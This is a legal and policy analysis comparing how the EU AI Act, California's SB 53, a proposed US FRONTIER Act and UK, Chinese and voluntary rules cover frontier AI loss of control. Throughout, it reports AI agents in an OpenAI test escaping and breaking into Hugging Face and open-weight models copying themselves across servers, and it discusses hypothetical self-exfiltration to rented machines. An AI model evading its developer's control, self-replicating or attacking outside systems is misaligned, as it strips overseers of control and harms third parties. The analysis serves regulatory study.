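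In the July bill, the sponsors narrowed the ban to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Section 9 would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas. The word "new", read literally, might exempt laws already in force, but the summary from Trahan's office gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. If the final text kept that wording, the courts would have to decide whether existing laws are covered.

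Supporters of a ceiling want companies to follow one set of rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

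These figures support the FRONTIER Act less than they appear to. They cover state AI laws of every kind, while the bill's summary names only three state statutes as targets. About $561 billion of the saving is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Having to send different reports to several states is a real burden for a developer, but a much smaller one than these figures describe.

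The bill as introduced only partly supports opponents' frequent argument that a ceiling would weaken protection. The federal penalty could grow by $1 million a day, whereas California's is capped at $1 million per violation, and the bill would require audits of developers that only Illinois now requires to be audited. The greater loss of protection would come later. If a model copied itself to rented servers, as in the first hypothetical case, a state could not require developers to report such an event within hours. It would have to wait for Congress or federal officials to act.

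Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November 2026 she released a new outline that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus and sponsor of a separate bill on shutdown powers, would also reject a federal ceiling on state protections.

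Trahan had not published the revised bill's text by late November, and the outline does not settle whether a state law would count as "more protective" if, for example, it demanded faster incident reports than the federal law but covered fewer kinds of incident. Companies would probably litigate every close case. The industry would also lose much of what it hoped to get from a federal law, because this one would only set a floor.

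Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to start again. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a combined AI bill on the House floor in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but their 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster.

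Trump could also veto the result. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that his March 2026 legislative framework called on Congress to preempt state laws on developers' liability and to avoid creating a new federal rulemaking agency. The FRONTIER Act would give rulemaking power to a new under secretary of commerce. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued in June that preemption would need support from both parties. That is still true after the election, though a different party now has to compromise more.

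### The United Kingdom

British governments have talked about loss of control for longer than most. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that in unlikely but extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely". In the same speech he argued against rushing to regulate, saying that nobody can write sensible laws for something they don't yet fully understand.

The Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That July, the new government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans, that it would seek to establish such legislation. No bill followed, and the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists none for frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which can only make recommendations, called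 for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

The UK has expertise in this area but no law. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the companies that make them, and its replication tests have supplied some of the best evidence on what models can do. But it has no statutory power to demand access to a model or stop its release. If it found that a model could copy itself off a developer's servers, it could tell the developer and the government, but the developer would decide what to do.

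At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments obtained safety commitments from 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. South Korea later passed a statute, but it imposes other duties and does not include this one. The British government still relies mainly on the companies' promise.

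### China

The Chinese authorities have described replication more explicitly than most governments, but in a framework that companies are not legally required to follow. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a national standards committee in September 2024, lists among future risks AI systems that acquire outside resources, replicate themselves and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0, published a year later, adds the prevention of loss of control to the guiding principles and recommends emergency measures for cutting a system off.

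China's amended Cybersecurity Law binds companies, but its article on AI directs the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. Regulators can use the article as a basis for later rules, but it doesn't specifically require developers to keep a model contained. The 10 million yuan fine comes from a separate part of the law that requires anyone running a network to keep it secure. It applies only to the gravest consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions.

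China's more detailed AI rules mostly don't address systems that replicate or escape control. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, and much of the authorities' review concerns content. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model but offers no service to the public in China. If such a company's test agents attacked another firm, as OpenAI's did, the company could be liable under ordinary hacking and network security law, but it would face no penalty for disregarding the framework.

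Chinese guidance may carry more weight in practice than its legal status suggests. The authorities that issue it also decide whether a company may launch its chatbot, so companies have good reason to follow it. The committee behind the framework also wrote technical requirements for generative AI services that officials later used to assess registration applications. The advice on loss of control could become a condition of registration in the same way, though nothing yet obliges regulators to make it one.

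### Voluntary rules and Anthropic's pledge to pause

The first argument for voluntary rules is that they can be adopted quickly. The White House had a signed text ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026. A model released when the Commission began its work would have been obsolete long before then.

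Companies also know more about their models than legislators do. Most of the engineers who understand how agents get out of a sandbox work for the developers, and they can change an internal policy within weeks of finding a new weakness. A legislature that acts too early may choose the wrong measure. For example, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both identify frontier models by training computation, but the best models now get more of their ability from computation spent on each answer. Colorado may also have acted too early, since it replaced its law before the main duties applied. But the federal lawsuit and the industry's opposition make it hard to tell how far doubts about the law itself led to the change.

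The usual reply is that a company can drop a promise when it becomes expensive, and Anthropic is the clearest example. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, no longer contains that pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now relies more on publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

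Anthropic needed nobody's permission to change its scaling policy. California's SB 53, already in force, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but Anthropic had published a separate document for that purpose in December 2025 and kept the scaling policy voluntary. Developers also write the required framework themselves, and they can revise it as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

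The pledge had some effect while it lasted. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards that the policy prescribed, although it had not established that the model needed them. The safeguards cost money and inconvenienced some customers. A pause in training would have cost far more, and Anthropic never announced one before it removed the obligation to pause.

Anthropic's explanation is also an argument for legislation. If a company keeps going because its competitors will not stop, a rule that binds all of them removes that reason. An American statute could bind the American companies, but it would have less effect on Chinese developers. Any company that sees those developers as its closest rivals could still say that it keeps going because they will not stop.

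The EU comes closest to a rule of this kind. Anthropic has signed the EU's code of practice, which allows a signatory to go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risk acceptable. Anthropic cannot change the code unilaterally, the way it could change its own policy. But it makes the first judgement of whether a risk is acceptable, and it could withdraw from the code, although the AI Act would still apply to it.

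## Which models, developers and stages of development the laws cover

A frontier AI law imposes duties only if the model is large enough, has reached a stage of development the law covers, and has someone who legally counts as its developer. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 set these conditions differently, so a model can fall under only one of them.

### Training computation

The EU AI Act has two size classes for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that threshold when the guidelines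 came out in July 2025. Their providers (the Act's word for developers who put a model on the market) have duties on documentation and copyright, but none on loss of control.

Those duties apply only to models in the upper class. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, and the provider has to assess and reduce that risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has a single threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher.

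For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate total:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) used in training. The formula multiplies by 6 because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

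Take a model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The result is 3.6 times the EU threshold but just over a third of California's. The developer would have systemic-risk duties in the EU and none under SB 53. To reach California's threshold with the same number of parameters, it would have to train the model on about 83 trillion tokens.

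The open-weight models that copied themselves in the replication experiments were smaller. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two models in the first Fudan study, has 70 billion parameters. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the figure Meta has given, its training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. The table adds two more open-weight models, with assumed token counts. The 36 trillion tokens assumed for Qwen match the largest training set in the Commission's worked examples.

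| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training computation | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 200 billion | 30 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 36 trillion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 billion (of 671 billion) | 15 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

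On these figures, Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself through four countries in Palisade Research's demonstration, falls well below both thresholds. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the lowest total, even though its weights take up the most space, because the formula includes only the parameters it uses for each token.

The formula covers only the main training run, so the true totals are higher. SB 53 and the European Commission also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Commission also counts the computation used to generate private training data, even if the developer discards that data. Llama would still need over 50% more computation to reach the EU threshold.

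In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one. The Commission does not count the computation used to train the larger model towards the smaller model's total, even though the smaller model can gain part of the larger one's ability. The computation that an agent uses while it works does not count towards either law's threshold.

The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A developer can also calculate the total from its hardware by multiplying the number of GPUs, the running time, the peak speed and the average utilisation. For the 200-billion-parameter model, 20,000 GPUs, each running at half its peak of 989 trillion operations per second, would need about 42 days. Because developers plan purchases on that scale well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning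 that the model will exceed the threshold.

### Exceptions to the size test and the revenue test

EU law presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but the provider can try to rebut this by showing that the model is not among the most advanced. Promising good safeguards is not enough, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that a model has none.

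The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as one with systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, which has 60 independent members according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A small model that had already spread across many networks might qualify because of its impact. A small model that had only been shown to spread in a laboratory would be harder to designate, since its general capabilities would still be far behind those of the most advanced models.

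The Commission may change the computation threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and reports that work on the criteria for systemic risk was to wait. The criteria matter more for replication, because a threshold low enough to cover a 27-billion-parameter model would also cover many models that pose no such danger.

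Covering smaller models in California would require another statute. In the findings at the start of SB 53, the California Legislature states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

SB 53 also defines a "large frontier developer" as one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only these companies have to publish a safety framework and follow it. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish basic information when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents. But the civil penalty applies to large developers (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), so a smaller company faces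 no fine for failing to meet these duties.

Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are, though it is a reasonable guide to what the company can afford to spend on compliance. A new laboratory that raised billions from investors, trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and sold nothing for a year would not have to publish a plan for keeping the model under control. The EU's systemic-risk duties do not depend on revenue, so they would apply to the same laboratory as soon as its model came under the Act.

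### The dispute over models under test

Developers usually test a model's most dangerous abilities before they release it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers a model at that stage.

Two provisions of the EU AI Act support the view that it does not cover models before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Braun, Vallery and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, read these provisions as excluding any model still in research or development. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*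 reports that, for the same reason, experts think the Act does not apply to the 2026 test incidents.

The exclusion exists because the Act is product law, which in the EU generally applies when a manufacturer puts something on sale, not while it is being developed. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who describes the Act as product legislation and sees no clear consensus on how the regulator's powers apply to models still being tested.

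The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies throughout a model's lifecycle, from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities, so the lifecycle would include every later test. The duty to notify the Commission before training is complete supports this reading, since it would make little sense if the law applied only after release.

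These two positions conflict less than they seem to. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) distinguishes which models the Act covers from when duties begin for a covered model. If a company trains a model to sell it in the EU, the company's duties can reach back to the start of training. The lifecycle argument does not show that the Act covers a model the company never intends to sell.

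Whether the Act applies then depends largely on the company's intentions for the model, which outsiders can hardly check. After the July breach, OpenAI corrected its description of the stronger model from "pre-release" to research prototype. The lifecycle argument gives OpenAI duties during the test under the first description but may give it none under the second, even though the model and its behaviour were the same. A company that kept its most capable models permanently in-house would have the strongest argument for being outside the Act.

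The guidelines limit that argument because the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, including later versions. If OpenAI's prototype came from the same run as a model the company already sold in the EU, the Commission could treat the prototype as already on the market. OpenAI has not published enough about the prototype's training to show whether the two models share a run.

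### Models that a company uses only itself

A company can also bring a model within the Act by using it internally. The Commission's guidelines list this as an example of placing a model on the market, if the internal processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights in the EU. A model that screens a company's European job applicants would probably qualify, but one used only in a hacking test probably would not.

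Pistillo finds another way the Act might cover unreleased models. The term "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for the provider's "own use in the Union". This term applies to AI systems, meaning complete applications, and not to models alone. But a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles) treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The Act could therefore cover an unreleased model that staff in a developer's Paris office used as a coding assistant. The same use in San Francisco would not be "in the Union", although Pistillo also examines an argument based on where people use a system's output.

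The Act separately exempts systems and models made and used solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads the Act as covering models deployed internally unless research is their only purpose, but not tests before any deployment. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope, and cites the prototype's leading role in the Hugging Face breach.

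This argument is weaker when applied to general-purpose models, because the Act refers to providers "placing on the market" such models and never to providers putting them into service. A company could argue that lawmakers chose the narrower phrase deliberately, and that a recital cannot extend an article. Pistillo calls the question open.

### A model that escapes during a test

The argument became practical in October 2026, when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their test incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the investigation and the doubts about whether the Act applied. A Commission official quoted by the Italian technology site Punto Informatico conceded that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but said the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and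 affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The official's position is hard to derive from the definitions. Making a model available on the market means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone's permission. Affecting the market is also not the same as offering a model on it.

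The Commission has a somewhat better argument from the wording of the exclusion. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were acting on real servers. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. That definition fits a planned trial on the road or in a hospital better than an accident during a laboratory test.

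A court might accept the official's view, because EU judges interpret a law partly by its purpose. The systemic-risk rules aim to prevent large-scale harm from the most capable models, and an unreleased model can do as much harm as a released one. On the text alone, though, the experts who doubt coverage have the better argument about a prototype that nobody ever offered or used outside research. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

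The dispute matters less to the Hugging Face breach than commentators suggest, because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and not on the prototype. If Sol was on the EU market by then, the exclusion for testing "prior to" placement there would not cover it, and OpenAI would have had systemic-risk duties for Sol on either side's reading. The law would be harder to apply to an attack by a prototype alone.

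### Internal use under SB 53

SB 53 largely avoids the problem because its coverage does not depend on a sale. A person becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a frontier model with the necessary computation. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so it includes risks from weights stored unused on a server.

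California's law also explicitly covers large developers' internal use of their own models. A large developer's published framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its internal risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

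Some duties apply only when a model is released. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to others. Giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. If OpenAI's prototype took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, SB 53 covered it during the July test but did not require OpenAI to publish a transparency report on it.

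Unlike some other American proposals, Ted Lieu's Kill Switch bill would exclude structured testing from the events that trigger it. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also address risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors, where the July attack began.

### Open, altered and stolen weights

The developer is seldom in doubt when the company that trained a model also runs it, but publishing the weights lets others run it too. Under the EU guidelines, a company that uploads its model to a public repository for download has placed it on the market and remains the provider. A platform that only hosts the files, such as Hugging Face, does not become the provider.

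The Act exempts many open-weight models from some of the paperwork. The provider need not keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and a provider outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and must not charge for the model. A licence that forbids commercial use, or requires extra permission above a certain number of users, does not qualify. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so an open-weight model above 10²⁵ FLOP has the same duties as a closed one.

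Someone who modifies an open-weight model may become its provider. The European Commission applies this rule when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the modifier normally becomes the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

For the 70-billion-parameter model above, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose somebody fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of hacking transcripts, which would be a fairly large dataset for the purpose:

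6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The modification uses one five-thousandth of the computation needed for whoever makes it to count as a provider. Reaching that threshold would take 5 trillion tokens, far more than anyone needs to change how a model behaves. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as forward-looking.

The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that a small change had greatly increased the systemic risk. It would still need to find the modifier and show that this person had placed the altered model on the EU market. Someone who releases a self-spreading program is unlikely to have done that in a commercial sense. If the model had no systemic risk, the modifier would have to provide little more than documentation and copyright information on the changes.

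SB 53 is less clear about people who modify existing models. It counts the computation used for both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so a slightly altered copy of a frontier model is still a frontier model. But it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the necessary computation. The natural reading is that the modifier must have used 10²⁶ operations themselves, which would exclude almost everybody who alters a published model. A prosecutor could argue that the original computation counts toward the modifier's total, and no court has ruled on the point.

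Neither law treats a thief who copies a frontier model's weights and runs them privately as the model's developer, because the thief has not trained the model or placed it on the market. Ordinary criminal law applies to the theft. The company that trained the model remains a frontier developer under SB 53, whether or not it keeps the model, because that status depends on having trained it.

If the model copies itself, there is no thief, and the model cannot be the responsible party. The EU Act defines a provider as a person, authority, agency or other body, and SB 53 also requires a person. Under the Commission's broad idea of a model, the escaped copy is arguably still the original provider's model because no other person has modified it, so the provider's duty to reduce its systemic risk would continue. The same argument would apply if the copy retrained itself, because there would still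 be no human modifier to take over as provider. No authority has yet tested this reading.

### Coverage of the three cases

The table assumes that the model in the first hypothetical case is a frontier model under both laws, and that the altered model in the second has about 70 billion parameters.

| Test | Hugging Face breach | Model that copies itself to rented servers | Altered open-weight model with no operator |
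|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Probably above both lines, though OpenAI has not published the figures | Above both lines | Below both lines |
| Stage, EU | GPT-5.6 Sol covered if on the EU market; prototype disputed | Covered if on the EU market; disputed if it escaped from a test and was never for sale | Original covered since publication, without systemic-risk duties |
| Stage, California | Covered during testing, if above the line | Covered from the start of training | Not covered, because of its size |
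| Identity | OpenAI | The original developer; the copies have no developer of their own | The original developer for the published version; nobody known for the altered one |

In the rented-server case, California's law could cover a developer from the first day of training, and the developer could still dispute that the EU Act applied at all. Renting out the machines would not make the hosting companies developers under either law.

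The last case would remain difficult even if the size threshold were much lower. If the EU set it at 10²⁴ FLOP, the original developer would have to assess systemic risk, which could include the risk of someone turning the model into a self-spreading program, and might then decide not to publish the weights. If the weights were already public, the new duty would come too late to affect that decision, and the person who altered the model would still be far below the one-third threshold.

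## What developers must do about loss of control before harm occurs

A law can try to prevent loss of control by requiring developers to have a safety plan, to follow it, to let outsiders check their work, or to meet a state safety standard. If the law only required a plan, a developer that tests hacking agents could publish one and then ignore it. If the law also required the developer to follow its plan, a regulator could penalise it for leaving out a safeguard it had promised. An outside auditor might discover the omission, which the regulator could otherwise easily miss. But only a state standard could require a safeguard that the developer had never promised, such as cutting test agents off from the internet.

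| | Have a plan | Follow the plan | Accept outside checks | Meet a state standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Implied | Implied | Only by the European Commission | A general one: assess and reduce systemic risk |
| EU code of practice, for companies that signed it | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | No, each company sets its own limits |
| California's SB 53, for large developers | Yes | Yes | No, the plan only has to cover the use of third parties | No |

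New York's RAISE Act will impose much the same duties as SB 53. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks and to send the results to the science ministry. In Japan, the United Kingdom and China, developers have no binding duty specifically to keep a model under control.

### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

*Article 55* of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test those models, including by deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behaviour (adversarial testing). Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, release or use, record and report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware with adequate cybersecurity.

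The article applies to any systemic risk and doesn't mention loss of control. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread widely. The risk of a frontier model escaping and disrupting hospitals in several countries would probably meet this definition.

Article 55 is stricter than a duty to plan, because a provider that carefully followed a poor plan could still fail to reduce the risk. But it does not specify how much risk may remain or when providers must test. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, the law firm's copy of part of the Act's explanatory text, providers should test especially before they first put a model on the market. They do not need a regulator's approval to release it.

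A provider can use the EU's code of practice to show that it complies until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested. A company that meets a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so the regulator must treat it as compliant unless there is evidence to the contrary. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write in *Regulating AI Agents* that following the code brings the same presumption, but Article 55 grants it only for harmonised standards. The code also states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a company could follow every step and still be found to have done too little.

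### How a company decides that a risk is acceptable

The detailed steps are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired its working groups. By mid-2026, 24 providers had signed the code, according to Gardhouse and colleagues.

Signatories must assess every model with systemic risk for loss of control. The code names this as one of four risks, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as the risk of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An incident can meet this definition even if regaining control is not very hard. The Hugging Face breach comes closer to meeting it than to meeting a strict definition, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents for several days.

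The full assessment has four steps:

1. The company identifies the risks and writes scenarios for each, for example that a model copies its weights to rented servers.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model and studying past incidents and forecasts. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, either in figures or in words such as "moderate".
3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with tiers of capability that it has defined beforehand. It must add a safety margin, because a test may fail to bring out everything the model can do.
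4. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards, or restricts or withdraws the model, and starts the assessment again.

The company may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. For loss of control, it must set measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must also describe the safeguards for each tier and forecast when its models will reach the next one. Companies could set quite different tiers. One might set its lowest tier at a model copying itself to a prepared machine, the next at breaking into a poorly protected machine and copying itself there, and the highest at doing the same against ordinary corporate defences.

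So the company decides how much risk is acceptable, although it has to justify the decision. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies have to define their criteria in advance, which keeps them from adjusting their tolerance when they want to release a particular model. But a company could still loosen a limit under commercial pressure, because it may update its framework at any time. It must record what it changed and why, and give the new version to the regulator, the EU's AI Office, within five business days.

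The AI Office also sees much of the evidence. Before release, a signatory must send it a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company still makes the first judgement, but officials have specific evidence they can use to dispute it.

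Signatories must complete the full assessment before they put a model on the market. Earlier in development, they can run lighter tests at times they choose. A prototype like the one in the July breach might therefore never get the full assessment, even if the Act covers it. Testing can also be dangerous, because a company has to test a model without its usual filters to find out the most it can do. OpenAI was doing this when its agents escaped.

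The code's security rules apply to the first hypothetical case, in which a model copies itself to rented servers. They treat the model as a possible insider threat and explicitly mention self-exfiltration. A signatory must protect the weights from the model as well as from thieves. However, a model is exempt if any open-weight model is more capable, so the exemption covers more models as open-weight models improve.

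The security duty ends when a company publishes the weights. The company's other safeguards must then withstand attempts to remove them by further training. The original developer in the second hypothetical case would have none of these duties, because its model is below the EU threshold.

### Catastrophic risk under SB 53

In SB 53, the California Legislature defined catastrophic risk mainly by the amount of harm. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

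- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A model that could escape but could not plausibly cause harm on this scale would not pose a catastrophic risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, and they arguably evaded OpenAI's control. Nobody has reported deaths or damage close to $1 billion, but the definition also covers harm that could foreseeably have happened. California would have to show that the test carried a material risk of something far worse.

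The words "single incident" could be hard to apply if a model replicated. Suppose 1,500 copies each stole $1 million from a different company. The thefts would total $1.5 billion, but each would be far below the limit. SB 53 does not define an incident, so a court might treat the original escape as the incident and add up everything that followed, or it might count each theft separately.

### The framework and the quarterly summaries

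SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights from "internal or external parties". Unlike the EU code, SB 53 does not specify whether a model can be an internal party.

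The developer only has to describe its approach to each subject. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". The committee understood the bill to require developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could comply by stating that it did not use outside assessors.

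The duty to follow the framework is more demanding. If a developer promised to stop any test whose agents reached the internet, and its staff let such a test continue, it would have broken SB 53 even if nobody was harmed. But a developer that promised only "appropriate monitoring" would be much harder to catch, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less or to write vaguely. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

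Publication reduces that incentive somewhat, because customers and researchers can compare frameworks and criticise a weak one. However, developers can redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, provided they explain why and keep the full text for five years.

Developers send the quarterly summaries on internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are confidential, and only officials who need the information may read them. An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of internal models public, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but legislators removed that requirement. The reporting duty covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer has to summarise only the assessments it makes, and its own framework largely determines how often it makes them.

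If a test like ExploitGym counts as internal use, the state could learn from a summary that a developer was running hacking agents without filters. But SB 53 does not require the developer to wait for the Office's approval before running the test.

### Replication in the texts

Few of the texts mention replication, and the binding provisions of the two main laws do not.

| Text | What it contains | Force |
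|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No mention of replication | Binding |
| EU AI Act, Recital 110 | Models that copy themselves, as a risk that needs attention | Helps courts interpret the articles |
| EU code of practice | Self-replication as a possible cause of loss of control, and as a capability to consider | Voluntary, but companies can use the code to show compliance with Article 55 |
| SB 53 | No mention of replication; covers a model that evades control | Binding |
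| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | AI systems that replicate themselves, as a future risk | Guidance |

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists risks that international work on AI has identified, including models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" and models training other models. The recital contains no instruction to developers.

Recitals explain why EU lawmakers adopted a law, while the numbered articles set out who must do what. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot override the articles. The Commission therefore could not fine a company for breaching Recital 110. It would have to show that the company breached an article, such as Article 55, which includes a duty to assess and reduce systemic risk.

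Recital 110 could still help the Commission win such a case. If a company had ignored replication because it seemed far-fetched, the Commission could cite the recital to show that lawmakers had taken the danger seriously. But the company could argue that replication falls outside the definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on a gaming PC, has already copied itself through servers in four countries, so the basic ability is no longer limited to frontier models. The Commission could reply that escaping from a well-defended data centre and surviving on the open internet would still take a frontier model's capabilities. That seems the better argument, though no court has considered it.

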